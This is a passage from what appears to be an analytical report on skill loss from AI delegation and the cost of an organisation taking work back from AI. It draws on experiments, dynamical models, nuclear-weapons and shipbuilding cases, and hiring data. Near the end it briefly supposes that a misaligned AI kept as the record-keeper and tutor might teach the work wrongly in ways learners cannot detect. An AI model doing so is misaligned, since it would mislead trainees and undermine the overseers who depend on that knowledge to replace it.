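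Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers from AI change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working without it feels harder than before. Their participants also had little reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on how many problems they solved. An inspector who must clear a backlog after the office switches off its AI has more reason to persist.

### Trials that found no harm

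Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, paid for performance. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from a fictional boss about a business in trouble. Participants had to work out the cause from a short report and propose a solution, with or without an AI assistant. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the case without AI. The people who had used AI did no worse than the control group. Among less educated participants, those given the assistant scored slightly higher, by 0.17 standard deviations.

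The follow-up questions were about the case participants had just handled, so someone could do well by remembering what the AI had said, without having learned to diagnose a business problem. For this reason, Cruces and colleagues say that gains "carry over" and avoid calling it learning. Remembering still took some attention. Among people who got a lot of help from the AI, those who spent longer than average on the task scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on the follow-up than those who rushed.

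*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested people on new problems after removing the AI. The 124 participants used a list of clues to put six objects in the right order. During a 20-minute middle phase, some could give up a few points to have the AI reveal one object's position. In the final phase, without AI, all the groups were equally accurate, but the group that had needed the fewest points for each reveal took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for people who had never had AI. An office whose staff stayed accurate but took about a fifth longer would need more people to handle the same workload.

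Both trials paid people for correct answers, while Liu and colleagues did not. If AI mainly lowers people's willingness to try, paying them might be enough to restore their performance. But the tasks also differed greatly, so this is only a guess until someone varies the payment within a single experiment.

The trial by Maier and colleagues, which tested 704 people in the United Kingdom, is the closest comparison to the one by Liu and colleagues because it also used fractions. People who had practised with AI solved 62% of the final problems, and those who had practised without it solved 65%, which was not a significant difference. The assistant gave guidance at first and provided the full answer only if someone asked for it, which fewer than 40% of the AI group ever did. Maier and colleagues think that having to ask may explain why they found less harm. Their estimate is also imprecise enough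 to include a loss of six percentage points, so the two trials may not disagree.

### Tutors that give hints

If the harm comes from missing practice, an AI that leaves the work to the learner should cause less harm. Bastani and colleagues tested this with a second version of their tutor, which guided students towards the solution instead of giving it to them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that this version largely avoided the harm. Unlike the patterns of use in the other trials, this result is experimental evidence that the AI's design matters, because the researchers decided which students got which tutor.

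However, the students with the hint-giving tutor did no better in the exam than students without AI. Maier and colleagues cite one study with a better result, in which an AI tutor that followed good teaching practice outperformed active learning in a classroom.

Giving only hints also has drawbacks. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners, and they note that people may get the answer from another AI. They tried two ways of influencing learners without restricting them. The first showed people, after each problem, how much of the work they had left to the AI and what this meant for their practice. These people asked for full answers less often and did somewhat better on the test, though the improvement was only just statistically significant. The second awarded ten points for a correct answer reached with little or no help, but only one point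 if the person had asked for the full answer. People then used the AI less, but their test results did not improve.

A school can accept slower work because it wants students to learn. An employer usually wants the finished report or program, so an assistant that holds back the answer costs money every day. The employer benefits only if someone later has to work without the AI.

### Judging people by what they do with AI

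Organisations often have only AI-assisted results from which to judge whether their staff could still do the work alone, and these results can be misleading. Wu and colleagues used performance in a phase when some people had AI to predict how well everyone would later do without it. Their predictions were too high for the people who had used AI and too low for those who had not.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports on a game that people played first with AI and then without it. The AI helped while people had it but gave no reliable advantage later. People who did better with the AI tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). Yet people who had used AI rated their unaided play as more successful than the control group rated theirs.

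Bastani's students also overestimated how much they had learned. A manager who asks staff whether they could work without AI may get a sincere but overconfident answer. Lost skills can become harder to rebuild without anyone noticing until a test or a breakdown.

### From minutes to years

Most of these trials lasted less than an hour, and the researchers usually tested people right after taking the AI away. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the loss lasts for hours or days. It might be gone by the next morning, but they fear that small losses could add up over years of daily use.

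*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study by Rani and colleagues that shows how researchers could tell a short-lived slump after using AI from a growing loss of skill. Over several weeks, the study tested people before and after they used AI in a session. Accuracy straight after using AI fell from week to week, while accuracy at the start of the sessions showed no detectable improvement. The decline after use therefore looks more like a short-lived slump. But the study had no group that went without AI for the whole period, so people might have improved over those weeks if they had never used it.

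There is some evidence of longer effects in education. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework showed lasting losses in performance.

Few studies follow people as they recover. The Norwegian trial comes closest, but Pedersen and colleagues combined the results of all the colonoscopies each doctor performed after the AI was taken away. If the doctors did badly for two weeks and then returned to normal, the average would hardly show it, even though those two weeks would matter to a hospital that had to switch off a faulty system.

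Less is known about people who never learned the skill. A programmer who failed to learn Trio in a 35-minute session could presumably learn it in another 35 minutes, but a doctor who had trained with AI for years might need years to catch up. None of these trials ran long enough to test this.

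## How reliance and lost practice reinforce each other

Someone who delegates a task to AI gets less practice at it. As their skill falls behind the AI's, delegating looks more sensible, so they delegate more and practise even less. If this loop is strong enough, light use of AI could turn into full dependence over the years. The trials of AI assistance were too short to show whether this happens. Two research teams have used mathematical models, both from March 2026, to work out what would follow if it did.

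### One person and an AI

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who faces many similar tasks. The person's skill s runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance, and p is the share of tasks they delegate. The AI has a fixed skill, a. Skill changes at the rate

ds/dt = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps].

The term (1 − p)(1 − s) stands for learning, which is fast when people do most of the tasks themselves and still have a lot to learn. The term Δps stands for forgetting, and Δ sets how quickly unused skill fades. The factor s(1 − s) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows all change near either end. Delegation changes at the rate

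dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²].

Here (1 − s)² measures how badly the person does alone, and (1 − a)² measures how badly the AI does. People delegate more while the AI does better than they do and less when it does worse. κ sets how quickly they adjust.

Suppose an employer fixes p. Skill then settles where learning and forgetting balance, at

s = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp).

With Δ = 2 and p = 0.3, skill settles at 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54, for both beginners and experts. If the employer later bans the AI, p becomes 0 and skill climbs back towards 1. In this version, therefore, lack of practice lowers skill, but the loss is reversible.

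That changes when people choose the delegation level p themselves. There are then two stable end states, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to one from those that lead to the other. With a = 0.5 and Δ = 2, it runs through a balance point (a saddle) at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation level of 1/3. A person at this point is as good as the AI, so they have no reason to change p, and their learning offsets their forgetting. The balance is unstable because if they delegate slightly more, their skill drops below the AI's, which gives them a reason to delegate even more.

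Small differences at the start can therefore lead to opposite outcomes. With κ = 3, as in Huang and Vishnoi's examples, solving the equations numerically shows that someone with a skill of 0.4 who starts by delegating 20% of tasks keeps improving, overtakes the AI and gradually stops using it. If they start at 30%, their skill peaks at about 0.43, short of the AI's 0.5, and then declines until they delegate everything. If their employer had kept them at 30%, they would have reached 0.54 and overtaken the AI.

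Beginners are at greater risk because their boundary is lower, so even light delegation can take them past it.

### Why better AI makes dependence more likely

Suppose someone with a skill of 0.8 delegates 20% of their tasks, with Δ still at 2. If the AI's skill is 0.5, they do better without it, so they delegate less and less and eventually master the task. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the balance point is only 11% delegation, so at 20% they forget faster than they learn. Once their skill falls below the AI's, they start delegating more.

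Huang and Vishnoi prove the general result that more starting points lead to the low-skill end state as the AI improves. Anyone who delegates at all and has not fully mastered the task will end up in that state if the AI is skilled enough.

Better AI also hides the loss for longer. Huang and Vishnoi compare two identical people, one with AI and one who never has it. If both start out less skilled than the AI, the person with AI gets better results at first. This advantage disappears by the time the other person becomes as skilled as the AI. From a starting skill of 0.4, reaching the AI's level takes 0.7 units of the model's time if the AI's skill is 0.5, but 10.9 units if it is 0.9. A manager comparing the two people could see a benefit from AI for most of that time.

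The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI because, under its assumptions, anyone who practises without AI eventually becomes perfect. In a job where people can never match the AI, delegating everything might give better results indefinitely. People would still lose the ability to take over, but nobody would notice until the AI failed or had to be withdrawn.

A final skill of zero is also too pessimistic if people learn by reading the AI's work. When Huang and Vishnoi added this kind of learning, with strength β, skill under full delegation settled at βa/(β + Δ), which is half the AI's skill if β equals Δ. The low-skill end state is less severe but still exists. Both end states also remained in several other variations they tried, including AI that improves over time and people who misjudge how good it is, though much of this evidence comes from simulations rather than proofs.

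Employers also delegate to save money, even when the AI's work is slightly worse. Huang and Vishnoi note that their measure of performance can include time and effort. If it does, a cheap AI has the same effect as a more skilled one, so falling prices would also make dependence more likely.

### A threshold for a whole population

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model a population in a similar way. With the same letters as above, their equations are

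ds/dt = α(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − p) − βsp

dp/dt = γ(a − s)p(1 − p) + δp(1 − p)p̄.

α is the learning rate and β is the forgetting rate. People learn in proportion to what they already know, so a small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning. γ sets how strongly people respond to the AI's lead over them. The last term represents social pressure. People delegate more when average delegation in the population, p̄, is high, and δ sets how much more. As long as a is below 1, this model has the same two stable end states.

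Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps and varied the AI's capability, a. Average final skill stayed above 0.8 when a was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at a = 0.85 and 0.16 at a = 0.90. They place a critical threshold near a = 0.85, where skill falls most steeply as AI improves.

The threshold appears in the simulation because random variation pushes some people across the boundary. In the equations alone, full skill remains stable until a reaches 1. Since outcomes depend on where people start, the threshold must also depend on the starting values, which were a skill of about 0.8 and a delegation level of about 0.1 for everyone. Park and colleagues varied five other settings and found thresholds between roughly 0.82 and 0.92. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis that long-term studies still have to test.

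They also simulated an AI that sometimes fails. At a = 0.9, average skill ended at 0.127 when the AI always worked and at 0.346 when it was unavailable in a quarter of the steps, because each failure made everyone practise. The simulation ignores any harm the failures do, so it supports scheduled practice more than it supports making AI unreliable.

Park and colleagues report that making people do 20% of their tasks without AI preserves "92% more capability". The 92% compares a final average skill of 0.305 with one of 0.159, so people who had started at about 0.8 still lost more than half of their skill. Keeping the average above 0.5 took 40% mandatory practice. The formula for fixed delegation predicts a larger loss. With Δ = 2, someone who does a fifth of the tasks settles at a skill of 0.11, and keeping a skill of 0.8 means doing 89% of them. Nobody has measured these rates well enough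 to work out how many days of practice staff need, but both models suggest that an occasional AI-free day may slow the loss without preventing most of it.

### Would recovery take centuries?

Park and colleagues claim that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They reason that people with almost no skill learn extremely slowly. In their supplement, they estimate that raising skill from 0 to 0.5 would take about 2,000 time units even if nobody delegated anything.

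Their own equation gives a much shorter time. With p = 0 it becomes

ds/dt = α(s + ε)(1 − s).

At zero skill, the growth rate is αε, which is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 in their simulations, and 1/0.0005 is 2,000. But learning is this slow only at the very beginning. Every gain in skill speeds up further learning, and solving the equation for the time it takes to reach 0.5 gives

t = ln(102)/(1.01α) ≈ 4.6/α,

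or about 92 time units. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues themselves give a recovery time of 77.8, which matches the equation if skill starts at 0.01 instead of zero.

Recovery takes 92 steps in Park and colleagues' simulation, but they don't say how long a step lasts. If it is a week, recovery takes less than two years. If it is a month, recovery takes almost eight years, and if it is a year, 92 years.

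The paper also uses different values of α for different cases. For individual fields such as colonoscopy, it measures time in weeks and sets α to 1, so a doctor would go from zero to half of full skill in under five weeks. For school test scores, it estimates α at 0.013 without stating the unit of time. If the unit is a year, the same gain would take about 350 years.

Only that version produces a recovery that takes centuries, and its forgetting rate is equally slow, at 0.004. At that rate, a decade of complete delegation would remove only about 4% of a skill. In the simulations, people forget faster, at 0.03 per step. If a step is a month, ten years of full delegation would leave about 3% of the original skill, but people would recover to half of full skill within eight years. None of the reported sets of rates produces both a near-total loss within a decade and a recovery that takes centuries.

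### The data behind the rates

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate in each of four fields from a single observed decline. They acknowledge that the model was bound to fit, because they adjusted one rate to match one number in each field.

The declines are also doubtful. In aviation, 38% of pilots failed certain tasks in a simulator, and Park and colleagues treat this as a 38% loss of skill. But if many pilots had been barely good enough to pass, losing a few percent of their skill could have made 38% of all the pilots fail. For education, Park and colleagues use the 17% gap in exam scores that Bastani and colleagues found. The students in that trial were still learning the material, so the gap mostly reflects a failure to acquire skill and is weak evidence of how fast people forget. For colonoscopy, Park and colleagues accept the disputed fall in detection rates as reported.

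Park and colleagues' largest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They use each country's internet adoption as a measure of delegation. The model accounts for about 95% of the variation in scores with only three adjustable parameters, and countries with more internet use tended to have steeper declines. But people can be online without delegating mathematics, and any other trend that was stronger in well-connected countries could produce the same pattern. Each round of PISA also tests a new group of teenagers, so falling scores can't show that anyone lost a skill. They concede that these data cannot establish a cause.

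To see whether AI has passed the threshold, they divide its scores on four tests by those of human experts. The tests cover general knowledge, short programming problems, and the American medical licensing and bar exams. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in April 2025, so by this measure AI passed the threshold years ago. However, GPT-4.1 matched the experts on two of the tests, and once AI reaches a test's ceiling, the test can't show how much of a whole job it can do. The classification is also fragile, because using a lower published estimate of GPT-4's bar exam performance reduces its average to 0.83, below the threshold.

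Despite AI's high scores, people have not delegated most of their work to it. Americans still use generative AI for only a small share of their working hours.

### Has anyone observed the loop?

Researchers have mostly studied one half of the loop at a time. Liu and colleagues, for example, measured what people could do after using AI, but not whether losing skill made them use it more. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people rated their own dependence on AI over more than a year, and the average rating rose from 6.01 to 6.87. The rise shows growing reliance, but ratings of dependence don't measure whether these people had become less capable.

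In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the share of participants who were confident that they could check solutions to difficult problems rose from 86% to 91%, then fell to 68%, over three rounds of questions. Confidence in solving such problems without AI also fell as people relied on AI more. But people both overestimate and underestimate their unaided ability, so a fall in confidence may not mean a fall in skill. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that the longer studies generally examine whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason independently.

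Huang and Vishnoi describe an experiment that would test the loop directly. Researchers would follow people for many weeks, record how much they delegate, and regularly give them randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. People above the estimated boundary should delegate more over time and get worse on the unaided tasks, while those below it should delegate less and improve. If early reliance made no difference to later skill among people who started out equally good, that would count against the model. So far, Huang and Vishnoi have illustrated the method only with made-up data.

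Other modellers get different outcomes from different assumptions. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) models how human skill, AI skill and a shared online archive affect one another, and its results include healthy growth and rebound as well as collapse. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues allow AI to strengthen human reasoning as well as weaken it. They call irreversible decline a modelling hypothesis and an open empirical question.

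### The choice to keep delegating

In both of the March 2026 models, skill returns once people are forced to practise. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, any skill above zero rises back towards 1 when p is 0, and in Park and colleagues' model it does so even from zero. People stay dependent because they keep choosing to delegate. While their skill is below the AI's, the AI does better in every comparison, and doing more of the work themselves makes their immediate results worse.

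When someone returns to working unaided, their work is at first worse than the AI's would have been, and the gap is larger and lasts longer if the AI is better. Someone whose skill has dropped to 0.1 needs 3.1 time units of unaided practice to match an AI with a skill of 0.5, but 13.3 units to match one with a skill of 0.9. In the reversion test, the output lost during this practice is part of the rebuild cost R, so R rises as AI improves even if the person's skill stays the same.

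*The Capability Transfer* (2026) summarises work by Caosun and Aral on the "augmentation trap", in which a worker who loses skill by relying on AI ends up worse off over a lifetime than if AI had never existed. The trap arises when whoever decides how much AI to use looks less far ahead than the worker, or when a firm ignores what the skill is worth to the worker. It can arise even if the manager has correctly worked out the effects of using AI over the years that matter to them.

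Changing the incentive to delegate should therefore help. Huang and Vishnoi consider adding a penalty to each delegated task. An AI with a skill of 0.8 has a loss of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If delegating carries a penalty of 0.21, the total is 0.25, and people delegate as if the AI's skill were only 0.5. The AI is as good as before, but more people stay on the high-skill side of the boundary. People could also cut back on delegating faster whenever they find they do better than the AI, but this does little for those who have already fallen behind, because they rarely see such a result.

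### Employers, teachers and newcomers

In both models, people decide how much to delegate based on current performance and sometimes peer pressure. For many workers, the employer makes this decision. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that decides how much of the work passes through a person who is less productive than the AI. Involving the person lowers output now, but it slows the loss of a skill that the firm will need if the AI fails. A firm that takes this future need into account could stop the loop early, whereas one that plans only for the next quarter might speed it up.

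Huang and Vishnoi also assume that a teacher or another evaluator always scores the work correctly, which lets people learn from their mistakes. If evaluators have also come to rely on AI, someone who resumes practising may no longer get reliable feedback, and recovery could take much longer than the equations imply.

Park and colleagues include newcomers in their simulations of AI failures. In each step, 2% of the population leaves, and the replacements arrive with the average skill of those who remain. As the average falls, each new group starts lower. When newcomers instead started with a skill level of 0.5, as schools might ensure, the population still became dependent, but more slowly. However, the simulations leave out teaching, so newcomers can improve by practising even if no experts are left.

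Shared knowledge could decline too. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, describes a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. If AI gives them the answer, they stop contributing, and society can settle at a low level of shared knowledge. One person starting to practise again would do little to restore it. Kallel stresses that this outcome is not inevitable and recommends better ways of collecting knowledge that people have checked.

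*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how novices pick up tacit knowledge by working next to experts. The best experts each pass on what they know to several novices. Automating entry-level work raises output immediately, but it can reduce growth and welfare later if it moves novices away from the best experts, even if firms hire as many novices as before.

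## Lost tacit knowledge and the cost of rebuilding it

A person who loses a skill can usually relearn it from a colleague or teacher, but an organisation whose last skilled practitioner has left may have only the manual. The more the work relied on tacit knowledge, which no manual fully contains, the less the manual will help.

### Could the world forget how to build the bomb?

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 paper (reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996) that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. Most people assume this is impossible because the physics is widely published. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that textbooks and drawings will survive, but they argue that skills decay without practice and die out if no new generation learns them from the old one. After a long enough break in design and production (they suggest two generations), engineers with complete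 documents would still have to reinvent the weapon. They see no reason why regaining a lost skill should be easier than acquiring it was the first time.

Part of Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of it. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, they write that Soviet designers took four years to reproduce the design, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Iraq later bought much of the equipment it needed and obtained relevant computer programs, but after some fifteen years it still had no weapon. International inspectors who examined the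 programme after 1991 found a shortage of skilled people.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The American laboratories had put more of their knowledge into software than anyone else, with programs of up to a million lines. Weapons designers there insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement, and only a few dozen people in the country had the full experience.

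None of the copying attempts isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, and Israel bombed the reactor that Iraq probably meant to use. These countries were also acquiring a skill for the first time, whereas an organisation that takes a function back from AI would be recovering a skill it once had.

MacKenzie and Spinardi list three qualifications to their argument, and each suggests that a human fallback may be easier to restore. People who know that a task is possible search more confidently for a way to do it. Related industries may preserve some of the skill. A crude version may require much less knowledge than the latest one. For example, a tax office that wants its inspectors back knows that people once did the work, can try to hire accountants, and might manage for a while with simpler checks.

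Tacit knowledge is hard to recover, which helps supporters of nuclear disarmament. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) lists the loss of this knowledge, along with the loss of materials and institutions, among the things that make disarmament harder to reverse. The same losses make it harder for an organisation to withdraw an AI.

### Fogbank

The United States lost the knowledge of how to make a nuclear weapons material code-named Fogbank. The material is used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. When the National Nuclear Security Administration began refurbishing these warheads, it needed new Fogbank but lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make it. The agency had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost everyone who had run it had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the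 office that audits federal spending for Congress.

The agency knew this was one of the programme's greatest risks. It planned to build a new plant early, practise in an existing pilot plant in the meantime, and look for a substitute material. The new plant started about a year late, and the agency did not use the pilot plant as planned. Fox News reported that the search for a substitute failed. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was finished in September 2008. Solving the production problems cost $69 million.

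One missing piece was something the original workers had never known. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that the new material fell short because a modern purification step removed an impurity from one of the ingredients, and the finished material needed that impurity. Nobody in the 1980s could have written this down or shown it to an apprentice, because nobody understood why the process worked.

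Lost knowledge explains only part of the delay. GAO also blamed an unrealistic construction schedule, disagreements about safety guidelines, and a programme manager who had no authority over the construction. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning and incompetent management contributed at least as much as the lack of a trained workforce. The Center and Nuclear Watch New Mexico were both arguing against people who cited Fogbank as a reason to build new warheads, so they had a motive to play down the loss. GAO had no such motive, and its findings largely support them.

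Fogbank's $69 million was also a small sum for the programme, roughly 3% of the $2.1 billion or so that NNSA estimated it had spent on extending the life of warheads and bombs between 2003 and 2008. The agency could afford to persist, and it could compare its new batches with the original material in old warheads. An office that has lost the ability to judge difficult tax cases has no comparable physical sample to examine.

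Sometimes an organisation can use old stock instead of rebuilding a capability. NNSA also failed to produce a substitute for a critical material in the B61 bomb. It kept to its schedule because the military relaxed some of the objectives, cut the number of bombs, and retired others from which the agency could take the material. An organisation that loses the ability to provide a service can't do this, because services leave no stock to reuse.

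### British submarines

Britain's Astute submarines show how expensive a break in orders can be when the capability belongs to an entire industry. The Ministry of Defence ordered the last submarine of the previous class in 1992 and the first three Astutes in 1997. Between those orders, experienced designers and engineers left both the shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness and the ministry. By 2009, the first three boats were 57 months late and about £1.35 billion (53%) over their approved cost, based on figures from the National Audit Office's yearly review of major defence projects.

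The gap was again only one of the causes. The ministry had handed much of the responsibility for the design to a contractor with little experience in that role, and new design software caused further problems. Still, missing skill seems to have mattered a good deal, since the programme's remedy in 2003 was to bring in engineers from Electric Boat, an American company that had continued to design and build nuclear submarines.

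Britain could borrow the skill because an ally had kept it. Similarly, if one hospital delegates a diagnosis to AI and later regrets it, it can hire doctors from hospitals that didn't. If all hospitals delegate it at about the same time, none will have doctors with the skill for the others to hire, and the rebuild cost R rises for each hospital even though each made the same choice as the single hospital did.

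### Learning curves with forgetting

Economists have a simple model of how experience lowers costs and how a break raises them again. In many industries the cost of a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time accumulated experience doubles. If E is experience, measured in units produced so far, and C₁ is the cost of the first unit, then the cost of the next one is

C = C₁ × E^(−b).

On an "80% learning curve", each doubling of E cuts the cost to 80% of what it was, which makes b about 0.32. Forgetting enters as a yearly loss of experience. If production stops and a share δ of E disappears each year, then after t years the organisation has E × (1 − δ)^t left, and its unit cost has risen by a factor of

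(1 − δ)^(−bt).

Suppose an organisation loses 25% of its remaining experience each year (δ = 25%) and stops production for five years. It keeps 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of its experience, and the next unit costs about 59% more than the last one before the break.

The extra cost shrinks as production resumes, so most of it counts towards R. Take a shipyard that had built 16 vessels before the same five-year break. It restarts with the experience of a yard that has built about four, and must build another twelve to get back to where it was. Adding up the extra cost of those twelve vessels gives 2.8 times the price of a vessel before the break. (This ignores any forgetting after the yard reopens, which would make the total higher.)

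Researchers disagree about how fast experience disappears. In 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated that American yards building Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War, lost about 25% of their accumulated knowledge each month, which would leave only 3% after a year. In 2007, Peter Thompson used new data on the same shipbuilding programme and estimated a loss of roughly 4% to 6% a month. Lanier Benkard studied production of the Lockheed L-1011 airliner and in 2000 reported a loss of about 39% a year, which is close to the lower end of Thompson's range.

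On an 80% learning curve, a year without production would triple unit cost under the first Liberty ship estimate but raise it by only 17% at Benkard's rate. Thompson's and Benkard's figures look more credible because they roughly agree, and because a shipyard that forgot nearly everything within a year could hardly have become as efficient as the wartime yards did. Still, five idle years at Benkard's rate would more than double unit cost, so the 25% in the example is a fairly conservative figure.

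These estimates come from factories that kept producing while their output rose and fell. Researchers inferred the forgetting from changes in the labour each unit required, so some of the apparent forgetting may be due to layoffs or a new product model. Staff who stay on to supervise an AI may also forget more slowly than laid-off shipbuilders. But the formula assumes that experience is lost smoothly, and where only three people know how to do something, most of that knowledge can be lost when one of them retires.

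### When nobody trains the next generation

An organisation can also lose a capability without dismissing anyone, by no longer hiring beginners. If AI does the work juniors used to learn from, there will eventually be no senior staff to replace the current ones.

The loss takes a long time to show. If the tax office employs 200 inspectors, hires five a year and keeps each for 40 years, and an inspector needs ten years to learn to handle the hardest cases, then 150 of them can do so at any time. If the office now leaves all the junior work to AI and hires nobody for ten years, it will still have 150 inspectors who can handle those cases, and a smaller wage bill. When it starts hiring again, the number will fall to 100 over the next ten years, because the oldest inspectors will retire and no recruit will be ready to replace them. It will stay at 100 for another twenty years.

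Spending more money does little to help an organization rebuild expertise faster when that expertise takes ten years of experience to acquire. In the reversion test, a decision-maker who looks only five years ahead will therefore see no benefit from hiring beginners to rebuild it, however cheap they are.

Young workers' employment has fallen behind in jobs where AI can do many of the tasks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), updated in August, provides the best-known evidence. It uses American payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore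 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Young people in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than others, so the gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, which bears on the supply of future senior workers. The gap is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to carry out tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly assists the worker.

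The researchers tested several other explanations. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, but accounting for how sensitive each occupation is to them barely changes the result. The result also holds when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in technology hiring cannot fully explain it. Remote work is another possible explanation, because it may make training beginners less attractive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that it explains little, but Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that accounting for it considerably weakened the link with AI.

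Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to 9 after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something other than AI may be hurting young graduates, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic. Or AI may be best at what graduates learn from books, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

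The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected. By mid-2020 they had gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations, and they have since lost about 30. Reversing that gain accounts for the first 13 points of the loss, leaving about 17 to explain.

The most serious doubt is whether the pattern holds outside the firms in the payroll data. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in that data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large national survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents. Young people may also have found jobs at small or new firms, which the payroll sample mostly misses. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is similar in the two sources,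 at 23 and 21 points.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain. So the fall in junior hiring in exposed office work is probably real, but how much AI contributed is still unknown. The cause matters little for the human fallback, because a profession that trains fewer beginners for any reason will have fewer experts later. It matters more whether the profession is training fewer beginners, and employment at ages 22 to 25 measures this imperfectly, because some people may start later.

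### Could AI preserve the knowledge?

AI could help preserve tacit knowledge by recording what experts do and teaching it to their successors. Organisations tried to record know-how long before modern AI. In 1995, American weapons scientists were compiling an archive of theirs because they feared that skills built up during the Cold War were fading (Los Angeles Times, 1995). An AI could do this far more thoroughly. It could follow every case an inspector handles, ask about the reasons for each decision, and answer a beginner's questions years later. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that some tacit knowledge becomes explicit over time, and that machines now do work that people once had to do by hand.

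This might lower R considerably, though Fogbank shows a limit. Neither a human nor an AI interviewer could have learned about the impurity from workers who did not know it was there. Continuous measurement of the ingredients might have caught it, if someone had kept the data. AI might also have found the cause sooner by comparing old and new batches. The failure did have a benefit, since the laboratory now understands a process that its predecessors only knew how to carry out.

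Learners need practice as well as explanations. An AI tutor could set realistic exercises from old cases, but an employer would still have to pay people to work through them while the AI did the real work faster.

The plan also fails if the organisation has to withdraw the same AI that keeps the records and teaches the work. People who have found that a system misjudges tax returns would be unwise to let it train the inspectors who will replace it. If the system is misaligned, it may teach the work incorrectly in ways that beginners cannot detect. Records that people can read without the AI, or a tutor built separately, would avoid some of these problems.

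Someone has to check whether the records are good enough, whoever holds them. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that nuclear tests let weapons designers see whose judgement was sound, and that many designers dreaded relying on computer simulation alone. Archaeologists who have taught themselves to make stone tools have a milder form of the same problem, because they cannot be sure they work the way Stone Age toolmakers did. A tax office could test its records by having newcomers use them to settle real cases, but only while it still employs inspectors who can recognise the mistakes.

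## How equipment, workplaces and workloads are rebuilt around automation

A tax office could keep all its inspectors' skills current and still be unable to take its work back from an AI system. Returns might arrive only as data for the AI, the office might have moved to a building with no room for inspectors, and it might be receiving five times as many returns as before.

These changes can build up in stages. Designers leave out the controls that people used. Managers fit staff, procedures and buildings to the machine, and then the work grows until people could no longer keep up with it on their own. Missing equipment raises the rebuild cost R, and extra work raises the yearly penalty c.

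### Cars without steering wheels

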